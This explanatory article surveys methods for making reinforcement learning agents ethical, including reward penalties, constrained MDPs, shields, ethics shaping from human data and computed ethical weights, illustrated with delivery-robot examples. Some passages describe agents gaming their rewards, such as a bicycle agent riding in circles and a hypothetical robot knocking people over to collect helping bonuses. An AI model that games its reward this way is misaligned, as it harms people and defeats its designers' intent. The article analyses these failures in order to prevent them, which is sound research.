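# Reward shaping, constraints and shields for ethical reinforcement learning agents

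## How rewards, constraints and shields can make a learning agent act ethically

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave ethically towards people and one another. It concerns the conduct of the machines themselves, not that of the engineers who build them or the companies that sell them. The survey *Computational Machine Ethics* describes the work as integrating moral philosophy into the decision-making of an agent, which is any program or robot that acts in an environment. AI alignment is a neighbouring field with a similar aim. In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, Vishwanath and Slavkovik distinguish the two fields by their methods. Machine ethicists try to build ethical theories into AI, while alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend, using human preferences or consensus to determine what people intend. Some researchers present their papers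 as belonging to both fields.

Until recently, most machine ethicists expressed duties and prohibitions as rules in formal logic, and the program had to act within them. Such rules are easy to inspect, but nobody can list in advance every situation a robot will meet, and "harm" means different things in different places. Other researchers went to the opposite extreme, stating no principles and letting a system infer moral preferences from human behaviour or ratings. Such a system copes better with unforeseen cases, but it may learn to exploit flaws in its training signal. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, place these methods on a continuum and argue for the middle, where a designer states a moral principle and the agent learns from experience how to act on it.

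In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards whatever earns the most reward. If hurting people increases its reward and nothing in the reward penalises the harm, the agent will learn to hurt people. Vishwanath and Slavkovik describe current AI as arguably "utilitarian ... by design", because it always maximises some quantity, and they add that designers can still build norms and constraints into it. The label is somewhat generous, because a utilitarian counts everybody's welfare, whereas a reinforcement learning agent maximises whatever number its designer specified, which for a delivery robot may be only the number of parcels delivered.

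### The Markov decision process

Researchers describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts:

- a set of states S, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), the number that the agent receives for taking action a in state s;
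- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It may always pick the same action in a given state, or it may pick at random with fixed probabilities. Following a policy from the start of an episode (one run of the task) to its end produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and their discounted sum is the return:

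G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms do this by estimating a value Q(s, a) for every action in every state. This value is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts well from then on. The agent then picks the action with the highest value. In a small environment these values fit in a table, and in a large one a neural network estimates them. Early in training the estimates are poor, and the agent has to try actions more or less at random to improve them, so it can do harm long before anyone evaluates its finished policy.

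A small example shows how the methods differ. A delivery robot must choose between a short route, which earns a reward of 10 but harms someone on the way, and a long route, which earns 6 and harms no one. Each delivery is one episode, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). If the robot is trained only on the task reward, which is the reward for the job itself without any ethical term, it learns to take the short route every time. This is a conflict between task and norm, because the reward favours an action that a norm, here the prohibition on harming people, rules out.

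### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

The most direct remedy is to change the reward. Reward shaping means adding something to the task reward, or rescaling it, so as to change what the agent learns or how fast. In the ethical case the designer subtracts a penalty:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − w · V(s, a)

V(s, a) is the number of ethical violations that the action involves, and the penalty weight w is the amount of task reward subtracted for each violation. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, engineers often use reward shaping to speed up training without changing the best policy, but an ethical penalty works only if it changes that policy.

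At the fork, the short route now earns 10 − w and the long route still earns 6. With a penalty of 3, the short route earns 7, so a robot trained to the optimum still takes it and harms someone on every delivery. Raising the penalty doesn't reduce the harm until it reaches 4, where the two routes tie. Above 4, the robot always takes the long route and harms no one.

The threshold of 4 is easy to find here because the problem is so simple. It is the difference in task reward divided by the difference in violations, so it changes when either does. If the short route earned 50, the weight would have to exceed 44. If the short route harmed someone on only one trip in ten, the expected penalty would be a tenth of w, and the weight would have to exceed 40. A weight of 5, which was enough before, would then let the robot take the risk every time. Delayed harm also raises the threshold if future rewards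 are discounted. If γ is 0.9 and both task rewards arrive immediately but the harm follows ten steps later, discounting reduces the penalty to about 35% of its full size, and w has to exceed roughly 11.5.

An enormous weight works at the fork as first described, but it can also stop the robot from making deliveries. Suppose the long route carries a 1% risk of harm and the robot can stay in the depot for a reward of 0. With a weight of 1,000, the long route is worth 6 − 10 = −4, so the robot never leaves the depot.

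Penalties are still common. An article on AIhub describes them as a current practice for making a learning agent's decisions safe, and gives robotics examples such as penalising very large torques or carrying a glass of water over sensitive equipment. It also explains that on a path longer than the one in the fork example, it is hard to anticipate which action will lead to an accident, and so hard to know which action to penalise.

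*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) raises the more basic objection that many reward-based methods reduce diverse moral considerations to one number. A single score can obscure the trade-offs between those considerations, and it can encourage the agent to raise the score in ways its designer did not intend. Both objections apply to w · V when V counts more than one kind of wrong. V then determines how many lies count as much as one injury, even if nobody meant to set that ratio.

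Multi-objective reinforcement learning answers part of this objection by keeping the rewards separate. The short route would score (10, −1) for task and ethics, and the long route (6, 0). The designer must still state how the agent should choose between these pairs. Multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results gives the penalty formula again. Under lexicographic priority, the agent instead compares the ethical scores first and uses the task scores only to break ties, so no amount of task reward can outweigh a harm. The robot would then take the long route even if the short one had a task score of a million. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, report that other researchers have argued that the multi-objective framework is ideal for developing human-aligned AI, but they themselves find its ethical side underexplored.

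### Setting a limit on expected harm

A designer may have no idea what a harm is worth in parcels and still be able to state how much harm is tolerable. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is built for that case. It adds to the MDP a separate cost function C(s, a) and a limit d:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here t is the step number within an episode, and E is the expected value, the average over many episodes. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most d.

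Suppose each harm at the fork has a cost of 1, and the designer allows an expected cost of 0.5 per delivery. Let p be the probability that the robot takes the short route. Its expected return is 10p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 4p, and its expected cost is p. The return rises with p, so the best permitted policy sets p to 0.5, the highest value the constraint allows. The robot then earns an average return of 8 and satisfies the constraint, but it harms about fifty people over a hundred deliveries.

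No fixed penalty reliably produces this behaviour. The robot always takes the short route when the penalty weight is below 4 and never takes it when the weight is above 4. At exactly 4, both routes score the same, and so does any mixture of them. Algorithms for CMDPs usually solve this by raising and lowering the penalty weight on harm, called the Lagrange multiplier, during training until the agent meets the limit.

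Unlike a fixed penalty, the limit d is in units of harm, so the designer can choose it without knowing the rewards. If the short route's reward rises from 10 to 50, a robot with a penalty weight of 5 goes back to hurting people on every trip, while a robot with a limit of 0.5 still hurts someone on at most half of its trips. The designer still needs a reason for the limit, and 0.5 would be hard to justify to the people in the corridor.

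This limit applies to the average harm across deliveries. A per-episode limit, which caps the harm in each delivery, leads to different conduct even at the same value. The short route causes one harm per trip, so a per-episode limit of 0.5 rules it out entirely. An expected-cost limit of zero also rules it out, because harms cannot be negative and so average zero only if they never happen.

Averaging also hides how harm is distributed. Suppose a middle route earns 7.5 and bruises someone on every trip, and a bruise counts as half a harm. A designer might prefer a bruise on every delivery to a serious injury on every second delivery. The CMDP with its limit of 0.5 still mixes the short and long routes, because the mixture earns 8 for the same expected cost. No penalty weight w selects the middle route either, because that route beats the short one only when w is above 5 and the long one only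 when w is below 3. A per-episode limit of 0.5 does select the middle route.

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have formulated safety constraints in various ways. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) dates much of the field's progress to the years since 2015 and mentions a recent review that compares the formulations. Limiting the average cost may be right for an engineer protecting a motor from wear, but it is less obviously right when each unit of cost is harm to a different person.

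### Blocking the action

A shield leaves the reward alone and acts on the choice itself. It is a component that maps each state to a set of permitted actions:

Shield(s) ⊆ A

The agent may choose only from the actions in Shield(s). If it acts on Q-values, it takes the one with the highest value. In some designs the shield hides the forbidden actions before the agent chooses, and in others the agent chooses freely and the shield replaces a forbidden choice with a permitted one.

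At the fork, the permitted set contains only the long route, so the robot takes it and earns 6. It would do the same even if the short route earned 10,000 instead of 10. A shield also has an advantage over a penalty because it can operate from the first day of training, whereas an agent that learns from penalties typically has to commit violations to learn how much they reduce its reward.

All of this depends on the shield correctly identifying harmful actions. Someone must have written a rule that covers the short route or built a model that predicts the harm. When harm is uncertain, the designer must also decide how much risk is enough to forbid an action, which again means choosing a number.

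Checking one step at a time is also not enough. For example, the long route might lead over a narrow footbridge where, if someone comes the other way, the robot can neither stop nor go on without hurting somebody. Stepping onto the bridge harms no one, so a shield that examines only the next action allows it. A few steps later, the robot may meet someone, and the rules then forbid every action it could take. Designers therefore either make the shield look ahead, so that it keeps the robot off the bridge, or provide a default for when no action is permitted. Much of the work in constructing a shield for moral rules is deciding what that default should be.

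A shield added after training does not change what the agent has already learned. If engineers train the robot without any ethical term and then add the shield, its Q-values still rank the short route first, and it takes that route once someone switches the shield off. Tennant and colleagues cite the philosopher Peter Railton's argument that ethical reasoning that forms part of an agent's training from the start may withstand attack better than an add-on, which people can remove without reducing the system's other abilities. Ghasemi and Crowley argue that methods that encode duties as constraints or shields often struggle when the rules are ambiguous or the environment changes, and that they "do not cultivate lasting habits". They prefer to treat ethics as a disposition of the whole policy, in the tradition of virtue ethics.

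The complaint has some force against a shield added to an agent after training. It has less against a CMDP, where the limit shapes the policy throughout training and the trained robot keeps taking the long route without any outside component. And when a disposition that nearly always holds does fail, a correct shield that is switched on would still block the violation.

### When one norm conflicts with another

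A norm is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. People can violate norms, and norms can have exceptions. So far the robot has faced a single prohibition that conflicted with the task reward, and the right route was always clear, even when a method handled the case badly. In a norm conflict, the right route is no longer certain, because obeying one norm requires breaking another.

Tennant and colleagues illustrate deadlock with an example from Isaac Asimov's robot stories. A robot with strict laws finds that moving in either direction makes it more likely to violate one of them, so it stands still. Its inaction leaves the task undone and puts its human colleagues in great danger. They also point to experimental evidence of such deadlocks in robots with ethical rules. Standing still is the obvious default for a shield with no permitted actions left, but as the story shows, it is not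 always safe.

To see how each mechanism behaves, suppose the long route at the fork now crosses private land that the robot has a duty to stay off, and the robot cannot stay where it is. On every delivery, the robot will either harm someone or trespass.

With penalties, the designer needs two weights, w₁ for harm and w₂ for trespass. The short route earns 10 − w₁ and the long route earns 6 − w₂, so the robot trespasses whenever w₁ exceeds w₂ by more than 4. The method always yields an answer, but whether that answer is decent depends on how the designer weighs harm against trespass. It also depends on the task reward, which most people would think should not influence a choice between hurting a person and crossing a field.

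A CMDP needs two limits, d₁ on harms and d₂ on trespasses. The robot harms someone with probability p and trespasses with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so a policy can satisfy both limits only if d₁ + d₂ is at least 1. No policy can meet limits of 0.4 each, even though they look lenient. A strict shield also fails, because it forbids both routes and leaves the robot no permitted action.

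None of them ranks the norms. If the norm against harm has lexicographic priority, the robot trespasses and harms no one, and most readers will probably agree with that choice. Other rankings are harder to settle. A self-driving car may face a choice between risk to its passengers and risk to pedestrians, and Tennant and colleagues observe that different members of a society may want different rules to come first. They leave open whose values an agent should follow and deal only with how to implement values that somebody has already chosen.

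Once the trespassing robot has entered the land, it presumably ought to leave by the quickest way and damage nothing. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning a norm that applies once another norm has been broken. A penalty on trespass does not express this obligation, and neither does a rule that only forbids entry, because such a rule does not specify what a robot already inside should do.

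### Which methods researchers have used

A 2024 systematic review shows that the field has taken up these ideas unevenly. The reviewers searched seven databases for work that combines reinforcement learning with machine ethics or value alignment and found 605 results. They kept only the relevant articles and chapters published before 4 January 2024. The number of publications had risen steadily since 2020 and peaked in 2023.

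Most of the papers in the review changed either the reward function (22 papers) or the policy function (eight), the latter typically through learning from an expert's demonstrations. Thirteen used multi-objective reinforcement learning. Only three are listed under constrained or safe reinforcement learning, which is surprisingly few, since a prohibition translates naturally into a constraint. The categories are rough, though. One paper listed under ordinary reinforcement learning, on enforcing ethical goals over a Pac-Man agent's policy, uses a method close to a shield.

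The reviewers argue that researchers should take it as established that constrained, multi-objective and safe reinforcement learning can produce a good deal of ethical behaviour, and should now focus on how objectives and constraints can represent ethics. Their survey supports this advice, because they found it hard to see many of the test cases as ethical at all. A grid with some forbidden squares could as easily be a test of safety or of learning somebody's preferences.

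The tests also differ from one team to the next. Sharing resources fairly among several agents was the only type of test in common use. One team used a "public civility game" in four papers, in which an agent finds rubbish in its way and must take it to a bin instead of throwing it at another agent. Two papers had an agent play Pac-Man under a rule against eating the ghosts. Other tests used a simulated smart grid or a simulated financial market, and many environments appeared only once. With so few shared environments, researchers generally compared an ethical agent with one without ethics, and seldom with one built on a different ethical method. Such a comparison can show that a penalty or shield reduced violations in a paper's own gridworld, but it gives little basis for judging whether a constraint would have done better there or how the same method would perform in another team's test.

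## Ethics shaping: extra reward learned from human behaviour

In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) derive the ethical part of an agent's reward from records of human behaviour, a method they call ethics shaping. They assume that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever goal the person is pursuing. The method is meant to spare the designer from defining ethical violations by hand. Wu and Lin give the example of a robot that shops in a supermarket. Its designer can reward it for fetching items and paying, but without ethics shaping would also have to think of lost children, wet floors and elderly customers who need help, and set a reward value for each.

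An earlier method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from people's demonstrations of a task, so it needs recordings of people doing the robot's own job. Wu and Lin object that these recordings are expensive, tend to come from a small number of people, and may show poor solutions. Ethics shaping can use recordings of people jogging, running errands or wandering about. The robot still learns its job from the task reward, and the recordings affect only the ethical part of the reward.

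### Estimating what people would do

The data are pairs of a state and the action that a person took in it. For each state, the method counts how often people chose each action and subtracts the average count, which leaves a number Δ(s, a) that is positive for popular actions and negative for unpopular ones. The estimated human policy is then

Pr_H(a | s) ∝ C^Δ(s, a) · (1 − C)^(sum of Δ(s, j) over the other actions j)

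C is the confidence in the data, and Wu and Lin set it to 0.95. They took the formula from work by Griffith and colleagues in which people label an agent's actions right or wrong. The formula's derivation assumes that each state has exactly one best action.

Because the Δ values in a state add up to zero, the formula simplifies to (C / (1 − C))^Δ(s, a), which is 19^Δ(s, a) when C is 0.95. Suppose that at the fork in the delivery example, 11 of 20 people took the long route and 9 took the short one. The Δ values are +1 and −1, so the odds in favour of the long route are 19², or 361 to 1. The estimated human policy gives the short route a probability of about 0.3%, although 45% of the people took it.

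Such steep odds make sense for labels, because each label is a noisy report of a single right answer, so even a small majority can be strong evidence. They make less sense for behaviour, because two actions can both be fine. If 11 people walk round a puddle on the left and 9 on the right, the method estimates that people almost never go right. Scaling down the counts would make this estimate less extreme, but Wu and Lin don't describe doing so.

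### Turning the difference into a reward

The agent's own policy comes from its Q-values:

Pr_Q(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ e^(Q(s, a′)/T)

An action with a higher value gets a higher probability, and the temperature T controls how much higher. The method measures the gap between the two policies with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they agree and grows as the agent favours actions that people avoid:

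D = Σ Pr_Q(a | s) · ln( Pr_Q(a | s) / Pr_H(a | s) )

The agent trains on the task reward plus a shaping reward H(s, a), which takes one of three values:

- −cₙ · D, if the agent is more likely than people to take the action and Pr_H(a | s) is below a threshold τₙ close to zero;
- +cₚ · D, if the agent is less likely than people to take the action and Pr_H(a | s) is above a high threshold τₚ;
- 0 in every other case.

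The thresholds determine when a choice counts as ethically relevant. Hurting someone should incur the penalty, because people rarely do it, and helping an injured person should earn the bonus. Where people's choices vary, the method treats them as a matter of taste or of the task and does not change the reward.

The designer still has to choose the weights cₙ and cₚ. The robot's preference at the fork switches when both routes have the same value, and at that point it picks each with probability 0.5. With the 20 people above, D is then about 2.25. If the thresholds are 1% and 90%, for example, the short route loses 2.25cₙ and the long route gains 2.25cₚ. The short route's advantage in task reward is 4, so the sum of the weights must exceed about 1.8 before the robot prefers the long route. As with a hand-written penalty, the required sum rises with the reward for the short route.

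The penalty also increases with the amount of data. If 1,000 people had passed the fork and split in the same proportion, 550 to 450, D at the same point would be about 147 instead of 2.25. A busy corridor would therefore produce a far larger penalty than a quiet one, even though people behave the same way in both and the harm is no worse.

### Three simulated tests

Wu and Lin tested the method in three small simulations. In each, they ran SARSA, a standard algorithm for learning Q-values, with and without ethics shaping. They tuned the learning rate, the discount factor and the shaping weights, and reported the best performance of each version. They plotted the results as learning curves averaged over 150 or 1,000 runs, but gave no final figures in the text.

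In *Grab a Milk*, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid to fetch milk from the opposite corner. It earns 20 for reaching the milk and loses 1 for each step that doesn't reach it. Sixteen babies are on the grid, five of them crying. Moving onto a crying baby's square comforts the baby and moving onto a quiet baby's square hurts it, but neither affects the task reward. With shaping, the robot learned to hurt fewer quiet babies and comfort more crying ones, and learned the route about as quickly as before. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people did. Wu and Lin explain that the people reacted only to babies next to them, while reinforcement learning passes rewards back along the route, which lets the robot plan ahead.

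In *Driving and Avoiding*, the agent drives on a road with slower cars and injured cats. Wu and Lin use the cats to represent any vulnerable party, including people hurt in accidents. The car can go straight or change to a neighbouring lane. The reward is −20 for a collision and 0.5 for driving straight, with no penalty for hitting a cat. The shaped agent hit significantly fewer cats than the baseline, and its total reward and number of collisions did not differ significantly.

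In *Driving and Rescuing*, elderly people with dementia replace the cats, and the car rescues them instantly by driving through their positions. This is harder than avoiding cats, which the car can do in several ways, because there is only one way to reach a person. The shaped agent rescued significantly more people. It had about as many collisions but earned slightly less task reward, which Wu and Lin attribute to the extra lane changes.

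Wu and Lin generated all the "human" data in these tests with simulated walkers and drivers that followed ethical rules. In *Grab a Milk*, the walkers moved at random but avoided quiet babies and went to adjacent crying ones, each with probability 0.95. The designers had therefore written the rules themselves, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. The tests show that ethics shaping can carry a rule from data into an agent's policy, which is a reasonable first result, but they do not show that ordinary human behaviour contains the right rules. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, the systematic review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) discussed earlier, lists Wu and Lin's paper among those in which the designer, developer or researcher decides the ethics. That seems right, at least for these experiments.

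A fairer comparison would have been with an agent given a hand-written penalty for breaking the same rules. Without that comparison, the benefits and drawbacks of learning from human data instead are unclear.

### Why harmless shaping cannot make an agent ethical

Shaping can teach an agent the wrong behaviour even when engineers use it only to speed up learning. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen gives a simpler version in which each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so an agent can gain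 more by going back and forth for ever than by reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that starts in s₀ and ends in s_N after N steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

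γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

All the potentials in between cancel, because the agent gains each one on entering a state and gives it back on leaving. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did along the way. The same argument applies from any state onwards, so shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Subtracting the same number from every action's value cannot change which action is best. This proves the theorem that a policy is optimal with this shaping exactly when it is optimal without it. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that no other kind of added reward guarantees this. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the converse depends on an assumption about how the environment moves from state to state.

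This guarantee suits an engineer who wants faster learning, but it is useless to an ethical designer whenever the task reward favours harm. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot gives the corridor on the short route a potential of −100 and every other state a potential of 0, without discounting. The robot loses 100 when it enters the corridor and regains 100 when it leaves. The short route still earns 10 and the long route 6, so the robot still harms someone on every delivery. No other choice of potentials helps, because both routes begin at the same fork and any reward added or subtracted when the robot enters a state is cancelled when it leaves.

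The designer could try to stop the refund by creating a separate final state for parcels delivered after a harm and giving that state a potential of −100. The robot would then take the long route. But the final potential would no longer be zero, so the theorem would no longer apply and the shaping would be an ordinary penalty.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without shaping that starts with different Q-values. A low potential in the corridor therefore acts as an initial aversion to it. This might spare some people early in training, but the aversion fades as the robot learns how much reward the short route brings.

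Ethical shaping must therefore change the optimum, and it loses the guarantee that the new optimum is the intended one. A robot that earns a bonus for every person it helps to their feet may learn to knock people over. Something similar is conceivable in *Grab a Milk*. Because the state records only the robot's position, the robot could step off a crying baby's square and back on to collect another bonus. The penalty for each step discourages this, and so does the shaping reward, which shrinks as the agent's policy approaches the human one. The shaped robot learned its route about as quickly as the unshaped one, so it probably did not get stuck in such a loop. However, Wu and Lin do not prove that such a loop is impossible, and they do not discuss the 1999 theorem.

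### Whether most people behave ethically

Most people probably avoid stepping on babies, but human behaviour is a less reliable guide in ordinary driving. Teslarati reported that US regulators were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate human habits that blur the traffic rules, such as creeping at stop signs. If nearly every driver in the data rolls through stop signs, ethics shaping would penalise the car for making the full stop that the law requires.

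One answer is to select the data. Greenspun (2023) quotes Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk on Tesla's driving software, which learned by imitation. People graded clips of human driving, and the engineers used only those in which the driver had handled the situation well. In *Ethical behavior in humans and machines*, Hagendorff (2020) objects to training on everybody's behaviour and argues for selecting data on ethical grounds, from whichever group is most competent or "morally versed" for the task. Both approaches require somebody to decide which behaviour is good, which is part of the work that Wu and Lin hoped to avoid. Grading a clip is still easier than writing a rule that covers it, so selection may be a sensible compromise.

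Rarity is also a poor sign of wrongdoing. Pedestrians seldom use a loading bay, but a delivery robot may have good reason to. Wu and Lin answer that the data should come from people with many different goals, so that habits unrelated to ethics average out. This helps only if somebody in the data had a reason to use the loading bay. In a state that nobody has visited, every action gets the same estimated probability, so none crosses a threshold and the robot has only its task reward to guide it.

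Wu and Lin suggest keeping a queue of recent observations for each state, so that the estimate changes when people's norms change. The queue does not help with norms that depend on the past, such as a duty to return a borrowed tool, unless the state records that the robot borrowed it.

### Ethical choices that do not depend on the goal

Wu and Lin restrict the method to ethical decisions that are independent of the agent's goal, such as following guidelines that everyone normally follows, like helping injured people or not hitting animals. This restriction lets them use recordings of joggers to correct a shopping robot, because both should treat a quiet baby with the same care.

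It also removes much of what makes an ethical choice difficult. One of the paper's examples is an agent that robs a pharmacy to get a drug. Recordings of passers-by would show almost no robberies, and the method would rightly penalise one. But most passers-by did not need the drug and had little to gain from robbing the pharmacy, whereas the agent would get a large reward for it. The recordings therefore do not show how much task reward the agent should give up, or when something more urgent should override a duty, for instance whether a robot carrying medicine to an emergency should stop for a lost child.

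The experiments barely test the method in this respect. *Grab a Milk* has 48,620 shortest routes, and Wu and Lin say that ideally some of them avoid the quiet babies and pass as many crying ones as possible. Even if none did, the smallest possible detour on such a grid is two extra steps, which reduces the reward by 2. In the driving tests, a lane change reduces the reward by 0.5. No experiment kept raising the reward for harm until the shaped agent chose it, so the tests do not show how large a reward the agent can resist.

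*Driving and Avoiding* contains some real conflicts, because the car sometimes has to hit either a cat or another car. Wu and Lin settled these in advance by generating data from drivers who put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding collisions. That ranking is odd if the cats are meant literally, since a collision may injure the people in both cars. The results count cats hit and collisions over whole episodes, without separating the cases where the car could not avoid both, so they do not show which one the agent chose to hit in those cases.

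## Ethical environments: computing how large the ethical reward must be

Wu and Lin tuned their shaping weights by trial and error, so they had no assurance that the agent would still behave well if harmful actions earned more reward. In 2021, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar showed in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* how to calculate a large enough weight before training. They call the result an ethical environment. The agent in it is an ordinary learner with a single reward, which the designer has chosen so that the behaviour that earns the most is ethical.

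### From a moral value to a reward

*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) defines a moral value, such as civility, as a set of norms together with a function that scores actions from −1 to 1 according to how strongly they work against the value or promote it. The scores can also represent supererogatory acts, such as giving to charity, which are good but not obligatory.

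The designer turns the two parts into two rewards:

- the normative reward R_N(s, a) is −1 for each norm that the action violates, either by doing something prohibited or by failing to do something obligatory, and 0 if it violates none;
- the evaluative reward R_E(s, a) is the action's score if that is positive, and 0 otherwise.

An action that is blameworthy but still permitted therefore costs nothing. Together with the task reward R₀, which the researchers call the individual reward, these form an ethical multi-objective Markov decision process. It is an MDP whose reward is a pair of numbers:

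(R₀, R_N + R_E)

Every policy then has an expected task return V₀ and an ethical value V_N + V_E.

### The ethical-optimal policy

A policy is ethical if it never violates a norm (V_N = 0) and achieves the highest V_E that any policy can. An ethical-optimal policy has the highest task return among the ethical policies. This definition gives ethics lexicographic priority over task return.

The definition is demanding because an agent can fail the test by passing up a chance to do a supererogatory act, even though such acts are optional. The researchers admit that the definition may seem too restrictive but defend it as necessary for their guarantee.

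They also assume that at least one ethical policy exists, on the principle that "ought implies can". This assumption can fail, as it does for the robot that knocks people over to help them up. That robot does more praiseworthy acts than any harmless robot could, so no policy has both zero violations and the highest possible V_E. Without the assumption, an agent that receives the sum of the two ethical rewards could offset violations with praiseworthy acts. A robot that steals medicine once and gives it to three people would score −1 + 3 = 2, while an honest robot that could help only one person would score 1. In the 2021 paper, the researchers say that splitting the ethical reward in two prevents an agent from accumulating praise while ignoring norms, but if the agent receives the sum, preventing this also requires the assumption.

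The norms must also not contradict one another. The researchers exclude moral dilemmas, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a true dilemma has good arguments on every side, so a machine that decides wrongly does no more harm than a person would. This version of the method therefore does not cover the robot that must either injure someone or trespass.

### The smallest sufficient weight

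An ethical embedding combines the pair of rewards into one,

R = R₀ + w(R_N + R_E),

with a weight w for which every policy that is optimal under R is also ethical-optimal. Such a weight always exists if the environment is finite and an ethical policy exists. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, meaning policies that always choose the same action in a given state. Each unethical one has a lower ethical value than the ethical-optimal policy somewhere, so a large enough weight makes it lose. The largest of these thresholds deals with all of them. For a single starting state, the weight must satisfy the following inequality for every unethical policy π, where the star marks the ethical-optimal policy and Vₑ is the ethical value:

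w > (V₀(π) − V₀\*) / (Vₑ\* − Vₑ(π))

Suppose a robot has three possible policies:

| Policy | Task return | Ethical value | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 2.5 | Score at w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −2 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 8 | −1 | 7 | 5.5 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

C, the ethical-optimal policy, overtakes A when w exceeds (10 − 5) / 2 = 2.5, but it overtakes B only when w exceeds (8 − 5) / 1 = 3. Between 2 and 3, the robot would choose B and still do some harm. At exactly 3, B and C would tie, so the weight must exceed 3. A designer who considered only A, the worst behaviour, would have set the weight too low.

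In a real problem nobody has a list of policies to compare, so the algorithm first has to find the relevant ones. Ordinary value iteration solves a known MDP by setting the value of each action to the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of acting well from the next state, and repeating this until the values converge. Convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008, does the same with sets of value pairs. For each action, it takes the pairs achievable from the possible next states, discounts and averages them, and adds the immediate pair of rewards. It then pools the results for all actions in a state and discards every pair that no weight would make the best. The remaining pairs form the convex hull.

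In the example, A, B and C are all on the hull. A fourth policy with values (5.5, −0.5) would not be, because it beats C only when w is below 1 and B only when w is above 5. The algorithm next takes the two pairs with the highest ethical values and finds the weight at which the first overtakes the second. If the fourth policy were still in the list, the algorithm would compare C with it and get a threshold of 1, instead of comparing C with B and getting 3. On the hull, the runner-up is always the last rival that the ethical-optimal policy has to overtake as the weight rises. If there are several starting states, the weight must pass the test in each of them.

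### The public civility game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues demonstrated the algorithm on the public civility game. Two agents start side by side on a small grid and walk to their destinations. Rubbish blocks the left agent, which can move forward, left or right, or push the rubbish in any of those directions. The right agent has a 50% chance of standing still on the first step and otherwise always walks forward.

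The left agent earns 20 on reaching its destination and −1 on every other step. In the 2021 version, the ethical reward is 10 for pushing the rubbish into a wastebasket and −10 for pushing it onto the other agent. Pushing it aside without hitting anyone is permitted and earns nothing. The hull contains three policies:

| Policy | Task return | Ethical value | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
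| Unethical | 4.67 | −5 | below 0.52 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 1.2 | between 0.52 and 0.7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

Each agent's behaviour can be worked out from these values and the discount factor, which is 0.7. The unethical agent pushes the rubbish away at once, hits the other agent half the time and arrives on the fourth step. The regimented agent never hits anyone but uses the wastebasket in only half of the episodes, and it arrives on the fifth or sixth step. The ethical agent always uses the wastebasket and arrives on the sixth. Any weight above 0.52 is therefore enough to protect the other agent, and raising the weight to 0.7 only makes the agent use the wastebasket every time.

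The researchers set the weight to 0.71 and trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning Q-values. As they expected, its returns settled at 0.59 and 2.4, the values of the ethical policy, in fewer than 1,500 episodes. The run confirms the calculation, but a different result was very unlikely. The researchers had proved that the ethical policy is the best one, and Q-learning finds the best policy if it trains for long enough.

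In the 2022 version, the ethical rewards are 1 and −1, and the weight has to exceed 7. The incentives are the same, so a weight can only be interpreted alongside the scale of the rewards. As at the delivery robot's fork, the weight needed also depends on the task reward. If reaching the destination earned 200 instead of 20, an agent with a weight of 0.71 would throw rubbish at its neighbour again, and the weight would have to exceed about 6 for the ethical policy to be the best of these three.

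### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem takes the ethical reward as given. If the designer forgets a norm, the algorithm will compute a weight for an ethical reward that omits it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues deliberately leave the designer to specify the norms, arguing that observing human behaviour is not enough where a norm must hold without exception, such as a ban on stealing.

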